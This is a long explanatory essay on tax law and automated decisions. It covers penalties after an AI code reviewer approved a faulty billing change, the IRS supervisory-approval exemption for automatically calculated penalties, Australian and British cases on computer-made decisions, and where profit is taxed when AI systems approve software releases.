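
If the US company itself made all the missing sales and has already deducted their costs, the whole $5 million is extra profit. At the 21% federal corporate tax rate, the company owes another $1.05 million in tax, plus interest. A 20% penalty on the unpaid tax would be $210,000.

The $300,000 overcharge probably does not reduce these figures. A company generally pays tax on money it has received and treats as its own, even if it later has to give the money back. It deducts the refund in the year it returns the money, which would save $63,000 in tax.

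Whether the understatement is substantial depends on the company's size. The threshold for individuals, which applied to Lam and Olsen, is 10% of the correct tax or $5,000, whichever is greater. For most corporations, the understatement must exceed 10% of the correct tax or $10,000, whichever is greater, but any understatement above $10 million is substantial. The table compares a company whose correct tax was $8 million with one that is about ten times as profitable.

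| | Smaller company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tax | $8 million | $84 million |
| Tax on the return | $6.95 million | $82.95 million |
| Understatement | $1.05 million | $1.05 million |
| Threshold | $800,000 | $8.4 million |
| Substantial? | Yes | No |
| Penalty | $210,000, unless the company proves reasonable cause | $210,000, but only if the company was negligent |

The smaller company is liable for the penalty without a finding of negligence. For the same mistake, the larger one owes only the tax and interest unless it was negligent. The IRS can assert both grounds against the smaller company but can charge the 20% only once.

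The company may be able to avoid the penalty by filing a corrected return before the IRS first contacts it about an audit, because the law then generally treats the extra tax as if the original return had shown it. An engineer who traces the fault should therefore tell the tax department at once. An officer who signs next year's return knowing that the same sales are missing can no longer claim to believe the return is correct.

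### Whether skipping human review is negligent

For tax purposes, negligence includes any failure to make a reasonable attempt to comply with the tax law, and under the regulations it also includes failure to keep adequate books and records. No tax rule requires a person to read software changes. A court would therefore be unlikely to find a company negligent only because an AI reviewer approved a change, and would look at everything the company did to report its sales on the return.

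The billing company has a weak case on that broader question. It let the AI reviewer approve changes to files that determine its taxable income, no test covered the cases that went wrong, and no later check caught the gap. Comparing total invoices with the ledger before preparing the return would probably have helped more than human code review, since a person might also have missed the status code.

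The company could argue that, like Olsen, it made one isolated error, since a single wrong line of code caused the whole problem. Its argument would be weaker than his, because the error affected invoices for months and Olsen had at least checked the finished return. The size of the gap also matters. If the $5 million was 2% of annual sales, the company could say that nothing looked unusual, which the auction house could not. If it was a third of one product's sales, someone should have asked why.

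The company would need evidence for all this. The IRS must first produce evidence that a penalty is appropriate when it penalises an individual, but not a corporation. Records of how the company chose and tested its AI reviewer, and of what it did about invoices the ledger rejected, would serve the same purpose as the evidence missing in *Dealers Auto Auction*. On the facts given, a court would probably uphold the $210,000 penalty against the smaller company.

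### When a software supplier counts as a preparer

The law also penalises *tax return preparers*, who are people or companies paid to prepare all or a substantial part of a return. An employee who prepares the employer's own return does not count, nor does someone who provides only typing, copying or other mechanical help.

In rulings from 1985, the IRS treated suppliers of tax software as tax return preparers if their programs went beyond mechanical assistance and made substantive tax determinations. Under that approach, the supplier of an AI system that decides which receipts are taxable and fills in the return could be a preparer. The supplier of a general chatbot that a customer asks about tax has a better argument that it is not.

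The suppliers in the billing example are almost certainly not preparers, because their systems wrote and checked code that sends invoices, and neither supplier decided how to tax anything. An outside accounting firm that prepared the return would be a preparer, but it may generally rely in good faith on the client's figures unless they look wrong or incomplete.

Preparer status would only give the IRS a second party to penalise. A preparer that takes an unreasonable position on a return risks a penalty of $1,000 or half its fee, whichever is greater, and more if it acted recklessly or willfully. The taxpayer still owes its own tax and penalty, and has to recover what it can from the preparer under their contract, as Lee did.

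### The British officer who certifies the system

British law gives large companies a further reason to check the software behind their tax returns. Under Schedule 46 to the Finance Act 2009, each must have a *senior accounting officer*, the director or officer with overall responsibility for its financial accounting. The rules apply to a UK company if it and any other UK companies in its group together had turnover above £200 million or a balance sheet total above £2 billion in the previous year.

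The officer must take reasonable steps to ensure that the company has *appropriate tax accounting arrangements*, meaning ones that let it calculate its taxes accurately in all material respects. The officer must also monitor these arrangements and certify each year to the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), whether they were appropriate throughout the year. If they were not, the certificate must explain why.

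An officer who fails to take reasonable steps faces a personal penalty of £5,000. A second £5,000 penalty applies if the certificate is late, or if it is wrong because the officer was careless or dishonest. An officer with a reasonable excuse for a failure can avoid the penalty for it. HMRC does not have to show that the company underpaid any tax.

The American officer who signs a return declares that its figures are correct to the best of their knowledge, and faces no personal penalty for an honest mistake. The British certificate covers the system that produces the figures, so it is closer to the Sarbanes-Oxley statements on controls. That system includes the path from an invoice to the ledger. An officer who never asked how the company approves changes to its billing software would struggle to show that they had monitored the system.

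Suppose the billing company's British subsidiary is large enough for these rules and uses the same faulty code, which its American parent maintains. The subsidiary's finance director, who is its senior accounting officer, cannot read every change the parent makes. Reasonable steps would probably include asking the parent who or what approves the changes, and comparing the subsidiary's invoices with its ledger each month. A director who found the fault this way would have to disclose it in the certificate, but would have a good defence to both penalties. A director who knew nothing about the AI reviewer and certified the arrangements anyway could personally owe HMRC £10,000, much less than the $210,000 the American parent faces.

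## A tax law that requires human approval but exempts computers

The IRS needs more than one agent's decision to charge the billing company the $210,000 penalty. Section 6751(b) of the Internal Revenue Code bars most tax penalties unless the supervisor of the person who first decided on the penalty has "personally approved (in writing)" that decision. Penalties "automatically calculated through electronic means" are exempt. Courts have therefore already had to work out what a human approval requirement means when software makes the decision.

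### Why Congress wanted a supervisor's approval

Congress added the section in 1998, after complaints that IRS agents used penalties as threats. A representative of the American Bar Association told senators that the IRS would often say, "if you don't settle, we are going to assert the penalties". The Senate Finance Committee wrote that penalties should not serve "as a bargaining chip", and requiring a supervisor's approval makes it harder for an agent to use them as an empty threat.

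But Congress did not set a clear deadline for the approval. The supervisor only has to approve the penalty before the IRS *assesses* it, which means formally recording it as owed. Assessment is the last step of a long process. The IRS normally first sends a *notice of deficiency*, which sets out the extra tax and the penalty, and the taxpayer then has 90 days to challenge the notice in Tax Court. If the taxpayer does, the IRS must record whatever the court decides, and otherwise the amount in the notice. In 2016 a majority of the Tax Court held that a supervisor could approve the penalty at any time before it was recorded, even after a trial.

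The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, rejected that view in *Chai v. Commissioner* (2017). Chai had not reported $2 million he received for his part in a tax shelter scheme. The court reasoned that approval matters only while the supervisor can still refuse it, so the supervisor must approve the penalty no later than the day the IRS issues the notice of deficiency. The court also held that the IRS must prove the supervisor approved the penalty in writing, and it cancelled Chai's penalty because the IRS had not done so.

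After *Chai*, a missing or late approval could defeat a penalty that the taxpayer plainly deserved. The IRS's *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2023), a draft regulation, cites a case in which the Tax Court called a man's fraud "evident" but cancelled the fraud penalty because the approval had come too late. By then the Tax Court had set an earlier deadline than the one in *Chai*. Every appeals court to consider that deadline has rejected it, according to the government's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026). In April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a doctor's appeal on the question, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Supreme Court Passes on Case Challenging IRS Penalty Approval* (2026).

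The IRS points out that no court has ever found that an employee used a penalty as a bargaining chip. This is weak evidence that it never happens because, as the Second Circuit noted, a taxpayer who gives in to a threat settles, so the threat never comes before the Tax Court.

In the billing example, an IRS agent who examined the company's return and proposed the penalty would need a supervisor's approval. If the agent didn't get it, the company could avoid the $210,000 penalty, no matter how carelessly it had run its billing system. But the company would have to raise the missing approval itself, because the IRS's duty to produce evidence for a penalty covers only individuals.

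### A penalty that no employee reviewed

The Tax Court first ruled on the computer exemption for this kind of penalty in *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019). Craig and Maria Walquist of Minnesota had reported $94,114 of income for 2014 and then deducted $87,648 as a "Remand for Lawful Money Reduction", on the theory that US currency is not lawful money. They had also left out $1,215 of unemployment benefits. The opinion, published in Tax Notes' *Tax Court Upholds Deficiencies, Imposes Frivolous Argument Penalty* (2019), describes what happened next:

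1. IRS computers compared the return with reports from third parties, such as the state of Minnesota, and found a mismatch.
2. A program for examining returns by letter calculated that the couple owed another $13,832 in tax.
3. Because this was large enough to count as a substantial understatement, the program added the 20% penalty, or $2,766.
4. On July 26, 2017, the program sent the couple a letter proposing the tax and the penalty. An examiner would have considered any reply, but they did not send one.
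5. On August 30, the program issued the notice of deficiency.

No IRS examiner reviewed the penalty before the notice went out. The Tax Court held that the penalty was exempt from the approval requirement because a program had calculated it using a formula in the statute. An agent could hardly use such a penalty as a bargaining chip. The court added that it was hard to imagine any penalty qualifying for the exemption if this one did not.

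The court also considered what would follow if the approval rule did apply. Approval must come from the supervisor of the "individual" who made the decision, but no individual had made it. Treating the computer as the individual would mean identifying the computer's supervisor, and the judge responded to that idea by quoting *King Lear*, "that way madness lies".

The program used the correct formula but applied it to the wrong figure, calculating the tax on the couple's income without allowing for the part they had reported. The IRS corrected the penalty to $2,444 only after the couple went to court. The difference was small, and a supervisor might have missed it too. Still, a program can follow a rule exactly and produce the wrong penalty, just as the billing company's accounting system correctly added up an incomplete ledger.

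### What counts as approval, and what counts as automatic

A Treasury regulation now defines both terms for penalties that the IRS assesses on or after December 23, 2024. The IRS's *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2024) contains the final text, which had not changed by August 2026, according to an online copy of the IRS's *Supervisory and higher level official approval for penalties*.

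Approval can be any writing, including an electronic one, that shows the writer's assent. It needs no signature or particular words. Some commenters asked for digital signatures with an automatic timestamp, but the IRS replied that the statute does not require them. The supervisor also does not have to record reasons. If a supervisor approved penalties by clicking a button, as reviewers do on GitHub, a recorded approval with no comment would probably be enough.

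The supervisor can be anyone whose job includes reviewing an agent's penalty proposals. The House Ways and Means Committee (2025) complained that this lets agents get approval from "virtually any other employee". In December 2025 the House passed the *Fair and Accountable IRS Reviews Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), which would require the person the agent reports to, or a designated higher official, to approve a penalty before the IRS first writes to the taxpayer about it. The bill then went to the Senate. It would not change the computer exemption.

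Under the regulation, a penalty counts as automatic if an IRS program automatically generates the notice that proposes it. The penalty loses its exemption if the taxpayer challenges it or the underlying tax and an IRS employee considers the challenge before the IRS issues a notice of deficiency or assesses the penalty.

A taxpayer's reply does not always make approval necessary, as Example 6 in the regulation shows. The Automated Underreporter, a program that compares returns with reports from employers, banks and others, finds income missing from a return and sends the taxpayer a notice proposing more tax and a penalty for substantial understatement. The taxpayer writes back to ask for more time, gets it, and then sends nothing further. The program issues a notice of deficiency. The penalty needs no approval because the request for more time did not challenge the proposed tax or the penalty.

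| After a program proposes a penalty | Does a supervisor have to approve it? |
|---|---|
| The taxpayer does not reply | No |
| The taxpayer only asks for more time | No |
| The taxpayer disputes it and an employee considers the reply | Yes |
| The taxpayer disputes it but nobody at the IRS reads the reply | No |
| The taxpayer disputes it and an AI system rejects the reply | Unsettled, but apparently not under the regulation's wording |

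The safeguard therefore applies only when a person is involved. This makes sense if the only danger is an agent who abuses a penalty to force a settlement. But it is a poor way to catch mistakes, because it gives a second review to penalties that an employee has already examined and no review to penalties that nobody has examined.

One commenter warned that the IRS could keep the exemption by ignoring a taxpayer's letter. The IRS answered that its policy of giving evidence "full and fair consideration" should prevent this. It added that, if a letter were ignored anyway, it could not obtain approval from the supervisor of a "non-existent" individual. The National Taxpayer Advocate has reported that the IRS does sometimes receive a timely reply and fail to consider it before imposing the penalty.

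### Whether a program can find negligence

The National Taxpayer Advocate's main objection concerns the negligence penalty. A substantial understatement is defined by its size, but negligence depends on whether the taxpayer made a reasonable attempt to comply. The Advocate's *Require an Employee to Determine and a Supervisor to Approve All Negligence* argues that a computer cannot judge this because someone has to consider the taxpayer's state of mind, actions and motives.

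The IRS nevertheless lets the Automated Underreporter propose a negligence penalty when a taxpayer appears, for the second year in a row, to have left out income that a third party reported. The program cannot determine whether the third party's form contained a mistake or went to an old address. The taxpayer can explain, but may have moved, missed the deadline, or accepted the extra tax without realising that the penalty needed a separate answer.

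The IRS's reply goes back to a 2002 legal memo, in which its lawyers reasoned that the program applies "uniform factual criteria" and that no employee exercises independent judgment in the individual case. On this view, a supervisor would have no judgment to review. The Tax Court's description of the Walquists' penalty as arithmetic supports a similar argument.

That reply is convincing for the substantial understatement penalty, because Congress set the threshold and the rate. It is weaker for negligence, because somebody at the IRS decided that two years of missing income show a lack of care, and the computer applies that decision to people whose circumstances nobody has looked at. In *When Is A Penalty Automatically Calculated Through Electronic Means?*, a 2018 post on a tax procedure blog, Christine added that employees presumably try to use uniform criteria too. If uniform criteria were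 enough for the exemption, almost any penalty decision could qualify once someone had programmed it.

The Tax Court took a step in that direction in 2023, in an opinion published in Tax Notes' *No Approval Required for Automatically Calculated Penalty* (2023). Piper Trucking & Leasing had failed to file wage forms for its employees. The usual penalty was $250 a form, rising to $500 if the employer had intentionally disregarded the duty to file. The government normally sends two warning letters, after which an IRS program proposes the higher penalty, in effect treating the failure to file as intentional. Piper did not reply to the program's letter, and the court held that the penalty was automatic.

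*Lesson From The Tax Court*, by the tax law professor Camp, accepts that the IRS needs automation to handle so many taxpayers but objects to a programming choice that makes the maximum penalty the normal one. Camp suggests that the IRS should have to justify such rules when it designs the program. An official could then ask whether two ignored warnings are good evidence of intent, which may be more useful than having a supervisor approve thousands of identical letters.

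The National Taxpayer Advocate's *2026 Purple Book* (2025), a collection of suggested reforms, repeats the Advocate's proposal that Congress remove negligence penalties from the exemption. The Advocate does not object to automating mechanical penalties, such as those for filing or paying late. Removing negligence penalties from the exemption might require few extra approvals. Of the 38.2 million income tax penalties that the IRS imposed on individuals, estates and trusts in fiscal year 2023, over 98% were for late filing, late payment, too little estimated tax or bad cheques. Only some of the remaining 600,000 or so were for negligence. The Treasury has instead proposed exempting all accuracy penalties, including those for negligence, from the approval requirement.

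An earlier post, the National Taxpayer Advocate's *IRS Administrative Policy and Recent Litigation Weaken Supervisory Approval Requirement for Penalties*, cites a study in which self-employed people who received an accuracy penalty by default were less compliant for years afterwards. The post suggests that automatic penalties may provoke defiance, but people who ignore IRS letters may be less likely to comply anyway.

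### On which side an AI system would fall

No court appears to have decided whether a penalty is exempt if an AI system chose it by exercising something like judgment. The regulation's wording favours the IRS, because an AI model is a computer program and the test is whether a program generated the notice automatically, however it reached its conclusion.

The statute's wording helps the IRS less, because it exempts penalties that a computer has *calculated*. Suppose an AI system reads a taxpayer's records and letters and concludes that she made no reasonable attempt to comply. That finding of negligence is not arithmetic, although working out the penalty as 20% of the unpaid tax is. The same model might have reached the opposite conclusion with slightly different instructions. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading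 of an ambiguous statute, so a judge could hold that the exemption is narrower than the regulation makes it.

*Piper* is the IRS's best precedent because the Tax Court allowed a program to presume intent. But people at the IRS had chosen that presumption in advance and could defend it, whereas nobody chooses an AI system's conclusion about a particular taxpayer in that way.

If a court held that the AI system's penalty was not exempt, the statute would bar it, because no "individual" made the decision and so there would be no supervisor to approve it. To impose such a penalty, the IRS would need an employee to make the decision, perhaps with the AI system's help, and a supervisor to approve it.

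The exemption is probably best read as covering penalties that follow from a rule somebody fixed in advance, whatever software applies it. This reading fits the word "calculated" and the results in *Walquist* and *Piper*, and it would not affect the millions of routine penalties. Penalties from an AI system that weighs evidence would need human approval, as a human agent's do. The original concern about bargaining could also apply to such a system if the IRS let it negotiate with taxpayers.

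AI could also extend the exemption without proposing penalties, by reviewing taxpayers' challenges to them. Under the regulation, the exemption ends only when an IRS *employee* considers the taxpayer's challenge. If an AI system rejected the challenge, no employee would have considered it, so the penalty would still not need a supervisor's approval, even if the taxpayer had sent a detailed defence and received a reasoned refusal. The Tax Court could still hear the case afterwards.

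### Australia and Britain

An Australian court reached a different result in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Pintarich owed tax and a large amount of interest. In December 2014 the tax office sent him a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it said included the interest. Pintarich paid, but the tax office later said that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed most of the interest.

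An official had typed some details into a system that produced letters from a template, and had not checked the letter before it went out. By two votes to one, the Full Federal Court held that the letter was not a decision to waive the interest. A decision required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and the official had never concluded that Pintarich need not pay the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal concept of a decision must adapt to technology because officials increasingly leave whole decisions to computers.

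The absence of human thought helped the tax authority in both *Walquist* and *Pintarich*. It meant that the penalty in *Walquist* needed no approval and that the taxpayer in *Pintarich* could not hold the tax office to its letter. But *Pintarich* was about a template letter that misstated what an official intended. It is less clear how the majority's test would apply to a system that the tax office had set up to make decisions alone, since on a strict reading none of the system's outputs would count as decisions.

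Many British tax laws give powers to "an officer" of HMRC, and some taxpayers argued that a notice from a computer was therefore invalid. In *Khan Properties* (2017), a tribunal cancelled a late-filing penalty for that reason. Section 103 of the Finance Act 2020 now lets HMRC do anything an officer may do under tax law, including by computer, with the same legal effect. Parliament made the section retrospective, except for taxpayers who had won their cases before March 11, 2020.

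Section 103 removes the need to identify an officer, but the taxpayer can still appeal. It also suits routine notices better than decisions that require judgment. Some powers depend on an officer having "discovered" that tax is missing, and it is harder to say when a computer has discovered something than when it has sent a letter.

### How far the comparison with code review holds

All these rules bind tax authorities and don't govern a private company's decision to merge code, so they are relevant to code review only by analogy.

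The analogy is closest where a contract or change-control policy requires approval by a particular kind of person. If a supplier promises that "a second engineer" will approve every change, an AI reviewer's approval probably breaks that promise, because the AI is not an engineer, just as the software that determined the Walquists' penalty was not an "individual". The IRS had a statutory exemption for that situation, but the supplier would have to negotiate one. With a clause modelled on section 103, under which an automated approval counts as an engineer's, the customer would at least know what to expect.

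The distinction between calculation and judgment also applies to software changes. A script that updates the year in a copyright notice applies a fixed rule, which a company can check once. An AI reviewer that classifies a billing change as low risk is making a judgment. A company that exempts "automated changes" from human approval should therefore say whether it means changes that follow a fixed rule or changes that depend on an AI reviewer's judgment.

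A similar rule for software changes would create the same incentive. If a company required a manager's approval whenever an engineer had commented on a pull request, but otherwise accepted the AI reviewer's approval alone, engineers in a hurry would soon learn to avoid the extra step by not commenting.

The tax rule differs from code review in other respects. Congress wanted to stop officials from pressuring taxpayers, while code review is meant to find defects and keep authors from approving their own work. Both purposes of code review still matter when no person is involved. The Walquists also received a letter and a chance to object before they owed anything, which makes it easier to accept that nobody had checked the penalty. The overcharged customers didn't learn of the billing change until it had cost them money. A penalty is also invalid without the required approval, whereas code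 merged without approval keeps running until somebody notices.

*Pintarich* is the least useful precedent for a private company. The billing company could not keep the $300,000 by arguing that its invoices did not reflect a human decision, because the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act treats the invoices as the company's own.

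## Where profit is taxed when software makes the decisions

A multinational group has to divide its profit among the countries where it operates, because each country taxes only its own share. How the most valuable part of that profit is divided often depends on where people make important decisions. If an AI reviewer takes over some of those decisions, a country may lose its claim to the profit even if the group's products and customers stay the same.

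### Why the rules ask who decides

Most countries require the companies in a group to deal with each other at *arm's length*, on terms that independent companies would accept. An independent company normally expects a higher return for taking on more risk. A group can exploit this because it writes both sides of its internal contracts. An American parent could sign a contract under which a subsidiary in a low-tax country bears the risk of a new product. If the product succeeds, the subsidiary collects the profit, even if its only employee did no work on the product.

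The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries whose tax guidance many others follow, looks beyond such contracts to who decides to take a risk and who decides how to respond to it. It uses one test for the branches of a single company and another for separate companies in the same group.

### Branches and "significant people functions"

A foreign branch and its head office are the same legal person, so they cannot sign a binding contract with each other. The OECD therefore divides risks and assets between them according to *significant people functions*. For risks, these are the functions "which require active decision-making with regard to the acceptance and/or management" of the risk, according to the OECD text quoted in *INTM200300*, a page of the internal manual of HMRC, the British tax authority. Similar functions determine which part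 of the company counts as the owner of an asset, such as a patent.

The manual repeats the OECD's example of a head office that makes goods and a foreign branch that sells them. The risk of unsold stock belongs to whichever one actively decides how much stock to hold. The risk that a customer will not pay belongs to whichever one checks the customer's credit and then decides to make the sale. Another part of the company does not take on these risks if it only sets general limits on stock or credit.

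Countries have not adopted this approach uniformly. *The Relationship of Head Office and Its Foreign Permanent Establishments* (Austry, Vann and colleagues, 2025) examines 13 countries, 11 of them OECD members, and concludes that the OECD has not achieved the consensus it wanted even among these.

### Separate companies and "control over risk"

The OECD guidelines (2022) start from how contracts between separate companies assign risk. But a company that bears a risk under a contract must also have enough money to cover it and must have *control over risk*. Control is the capability to decide whether to take on the risk and how to respond to it, "together with the actual performance of that decision-making function". A board that signs papers for a decision made elsewhere does not have control. The people who decide should have relevant competence and experience and understand what their decision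 means for the business.

A company can hire someone else to do the daily work of reducing a risk and still control that risk, as long as it sets the objectives, chooses the provider, assesses the results and decides whether to change or end the contract. In one of the OECD's examples, Company A has Company B make its products and hires Company C to check their quality. Company A controls the risk of a product recall, even though Company C does the checking. Code review is also a quality check, so the person who approves a change does not necessarily control the risk that the software will fail.

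If companies in the same group do not follow their contract, the tax authority should go by what they did. Suppose an American manufacturer sells to a European distributor in its group under a contract that makes the distributor bear all currency risk. If the manufacturer charges in euros for years, it bears that risk itself. Mupela, Altıntaş and colleagues (2026) report in *Transfer Pricing 2026* that European courts have repeatedly disregarded formal arrangements that the companies' conduct contradicted.

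A contract's allocation of risk can be set aside for tax purposes even if the companies follow it exactly. If the company that bears the risk under the contract does not control it or could not afford the losses, OECD guidance reallocates the risk to a group company that controls it and could afford them. If several companies qualify, the risk goes to the one with the most control.

The guidelines are not law by themselves. British and Irish law refer to them directly, while the United States has its own regulations, under which conduct and control also matter. Two countries can therefore apply similar ideas to the same facts and reach different results.

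### Who gets the $20 million

A hypothetical software group has companies in Ireland, Britain and the United States. The Irish company owns the software. Under the group's contracts, it pays for failed releases and keeps the profit from successful ones. After every company has received an ordinary return for its work, $20 million of *residual profit* remains, which the group reports in Ireland.

Engineers in Britain used to approve every release. Now an AI reviewer approves them, and the engineers monitor the software after release. Two employees in the United States set the thresholds that determine which changes the AI may approve, and a director in Ireland has the authority to halt releases. The AI runs on rented servers in a fourth country.

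The table shows where the residual profit would go if only one of these groups controlled the risk of software failure and that group's employer could afford the losses. It uses the main corporate tax rates of 21% in the United States, 25% in Britain and 12.5% in Ireland, and ignores reliefs, US state taxes and the minimum tax on very large groups.

| Who controls the risk | Which company gets the $20 million | Tax on it |
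|---|---|---|
| The employees who set the thresholds | The American company | $4.2 million |
| The engineers who monitor the software | The British company | $5 million |
| The director who can halt releases | The Irish company | $2.5 million |
| Nobody | The guidelines give no fixed answer | Depends on what the countries decide |

The OECD's example of an investor and a fund manager supports the American claim. The investor decides how much risk to accept and how much money to hand over, chooses the manager and limits the manager's authority. The manager picks the investments from day to day, but the investor still controls the investment risk. The two American employees are in a similar position if they chose the AI reviewer, set the thresholds for what it could approve and regularly check its results.

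But the OECD also holds that setting general policy is not control. For instance, a group's board might set minimum stock levels for all its companies without controlling the stock risk in any particular deal. If the two employees set one threshold for the whole group and never looked at it again, they would resemble that board more than the investor. However, the OECD's policy-setters work above someone who makes the specific decision, and there may be no such person below the two employees, because the AI reviewer approves each release.

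*Monitoring.* Watching for crashes and reporting them is day-to-day work that a company can buy as a service. If that is all the British engineers do, their employer should earn a modest margin, perhaps $200,000 on costs of $2 million. The group pays that margin before it calculates the residual profit. The British claim to the $20 million would be much stronger if the engineers decided how to respond to failures, for example by withdrawing a release or restricting what the AI reviewer could approve.

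*Halting releases.* An Irish director who can stop releases but never considers doing so does not control the risk, because control requires actually making decisions as well as being able to make them. The director does not have to stop any releases, since the OECD accepts that a business may examine a risk and decide to live with it. A director who understood the failure reports, considered them each week and let the releases continue would be making the kind of decision that counts towards control.

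The Irish company also has an advantage because the contract already gives it the risk. If it has enough control to meet the OECD's definition and can afford the losses, it keeps the risk, even if the Americans have more control. The American company would still deserve payment for its part, which could be a share of the profit. If that share were 30%, the United States would tax $6 million and Ireland $14 million, for a total tax of about $3 million. HMRC's guidance on risk, *INTM485025*, covers both the threshold for control and how to price such contributions.

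In the last case, no company in the group controls the risk. The OECD expects this only in "exceptional circumstances", because independent companies would rarely agree to such an arrangement. It tells tax authorities to find out how the situation arose and then adjust the transaction to produce an arm's-length result. This case leaves much more room for disagreement than the other three.

The OECD limits a company that only supplies money and cannot judge the investment to a risk-free return, roughly what a safe government bond would pay. If the Irish company had put $50 million into the software and the risk-free rate was 4%, it could keep $2 million. In the OECD's example, the rest of the profit goes to the companies that control the risk, but in this case no company controls it.

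Britain might then claim the remaining $18 million because its engineers once made the decisions and still watch the software, and the United States might claim the same amount because of the thresholds. If both succeeded while Ireland went on taxing the full $20 million, the group would owe about $10.8 million in tax. Tax treaties provide procedures for settling such conflicts, which can take years.

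Losses follow the same rules as profits. If a disastrous release turned the $20 million profit into a loss, the company that controlled the risk would normally get the deduction. Britain could not consistently claim control only in profitable years. The group also could not choose which company bore the risk after seeing the results, because a company has to commit itself to a risk before the outcome is known.

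Replacing the British engineers may not have moved the profit at all. If they had only checked releases against standards that the Irish company set and enforced, their approvals were a service, like Company C's quality checks. The AI reviewer would then have taken over that service without changing who controlled the risks. Britain stands to lose the $20 million only if its engineers had been deciding which risks to accept.

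### Decision-makers whom a tax authority can locate

The most direct analysis of this problem is *AI and the Reliance on Decision-Making Tests in the Income Allocation Rules* (Collier and van Elzelingen, 2026), by two researchers at the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation. Richard Collier previously managed part of the OECD's work on taxing the digital economy, and Anniek van Elzelingen studies how countries divide the profits of multinationals. The paper argues that the rules do not expressly require natural persons to make the important decisions, but do assume that each decision has an identifiable decision-maker who works in a particular country.

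For the control test, the OECD defines control in terms of capability and performance, without mentioning human beings. An AI reviewer that weighs evidence and rejects a risky release arguably has both. The $20 million still cannot go to the AI reviewer, because it is not a company in the group. Its location does not identify one of the companies either, because its supplier can move it between data centres without telling the group. The branch test comes closer to expressly requiring natural persons, because it refers to *people* functions.

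Collier and van Elzelingen see AI as exposing a deeper dependence on decision-makers who can be identified and located. When a committee's members join by video from four countries, it is already hard to say where they made a decision. The control test was controversial for other reasons too. HMRC's *INTM485023* refers to "much debate" about the OECD's guidance on risk since 2017, and Collier and Ian Dykes of PwC discussed the difficulties of looking at conduct in a December 2025 post on the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *Oxford Business Tax Blog*.

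Tax authorities also assume that people make the decisions when they ask for evidence. According to PwC's *HMRC release important guidance* (2024), British audits concentrate on senior decision-makers and examine their decisions in forensic detail. *AI and tax* (Geale and Varrasso, 2026) finds that Australia's guidance on moving valuable assets such as software abroad also calls for records of human decisions. A company whose AI system makes the decisions may have extensive logs but lack the evidence the authority asks for.

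### Other places to put the profit

One response is to tax profit where the people who design and supervise the AI system work. This requires the least change to existing rules, and the fund manager example supports it. *The Impact of AI Tools on Transfer Pricing and Value Creation* takes a related approach. It would allocate profit to the companies that develop and fund AI tools, with special attention to who controls the risk of investing in them.

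The approach gives unstable results when it depends on very few people. If the two American employees moved to Ireland, the tax on the $20 million could fall from $4.2 million to $2.5 million, although the United States might tax the group on what it had moved. The approach is also of little use if the people who designed the AI reviewer work for an outside supplier, because the supplier has earned its fee and has no claim to the group's residual profit.

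A company that only rents cloud computing usually has no branch where the servers are. Even if it had one, a server without staff performs no significant people functions, so the OECD's approach would assign the branch little or no profit. A country with many data centres might prefer to tax profit where the AI system runs. Geale and Varrasso imagine a system on an American server that manages customers and sets prices for an Australian firm, and ask which country should tax the resulting profit. They count 3,994 data centres in the United States and 268 in Australia. Taxing profit where the servers are would therefore favour the United States, although a group can move computing work more easily than staff.

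The profit could instead go to the company that owns the AI system or what it produces. Mondaq's *Transfer Pricing and AI Generated Intellectual Property* considers whether the return should go to the company that operates the system, the one that paid for its development, or several companies together. Rewarding legal ownership alone would bring back the problem that the control test was meant to solve, since a group can register its software wherever tax is low. The article suggests that dividing the profit between the companies may be easier to defend. That would still require deciding how much each company's contribution is worth.

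A formula would avoid the search for a decision-maker. Suppose countries divided the $20 million half by sales and half by payroll:

| | Share of sales | Share of payroll | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 60% | $11 million |
| Britain | 30% | 30% | $6 million |
| Ireland | 20% | 10% | $3 million |

Nobody would have to ask who set the AI reviewer's thresholds, but automation would still affect the payroll half of the formula. If the group cut its British staff and hired in the United States until Britain's share of payroll fell to 10%, Britain's share of the profit would drop to $4 million. Using sales alone would prevent this, but would allocate no profit to a country where people developed the software but nobody bought it.

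The bigger obstacle is that countries have to agree on the formula, and each can work out in advance which version suits it. According to Austry and colleagues, the OECD's model treaty allowed a formula for branches until 2010 if the country customarily used one and the result was close to arm's length. A more ambitious plan, Pillar One, would have used a formula to give countries with many customers a share of the largest groups' profits. The Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *Revisiting the Old, Facing the New* (2026), the programme of a June conference, described it as "officially declared dead".

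Some people would rather tax AI directly. *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?* (Hebous and Klemm, 2026) opposes this because it could be inefficient and people would ultimately bear the burden. It favors taxes on unusually high profits across the digital economy. A government that adopted such a tax would still have to settle which country could collect it.

For the software group, the best reading of the current rules seems to be that profit is taxed where the people who set and revise the AI reviewer's powers are, provided they keep checking its results. If nobody does that work, no person is in control, and dividing the profit by a formula looks more attractive, even though agreeing on one would be difficult.

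### What the OECD and the UN were working on in 2026

Neither organisation appears to have adopted a rule on AI decision-makers by early December 2026. In June the OECD published draft revisions to its guidance on services between companies in the same group. It asked for comments by July 22 and planned a public consultation for November. According to EY's *OECD releases Public Consultation Document on Transfer Pricing Guidelines revision* (2026), the draft reorganises the chapter and adds 21 examples but leaves the general principles unchanged. EY's summary does not mention any special treatment of AI.

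The draft could still affect the British engineers, because monitoring software for another group company is a service. The draft lists e-mails, internal approvals and IT tickets among the records that can show what a service involved. These records would help show whether the engineers only reported failures or also decided what to do about them.

In February 2026 the OECD published a revised calculation tool for Amount B and answers to questions about it, according to EY (2026). Amount B is a simplified, standard method for pricing the basic wholesale distribution of physical goods. It does not cover software, so it would not help divide the $20 million.

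*Tech Heats Up Growing Reporting Risks* (Harshberger, 2026) reports that a United Nations discussion in February covered whether and how to promote advance pricing agreements, in which a tax authority accepts a group's pricing method before the group files its returns. The software group could seek an agreement with all three countries, which would protect it from paying tax twice on the same profit, at least until it changed what the AI reviewer was allowed to do.

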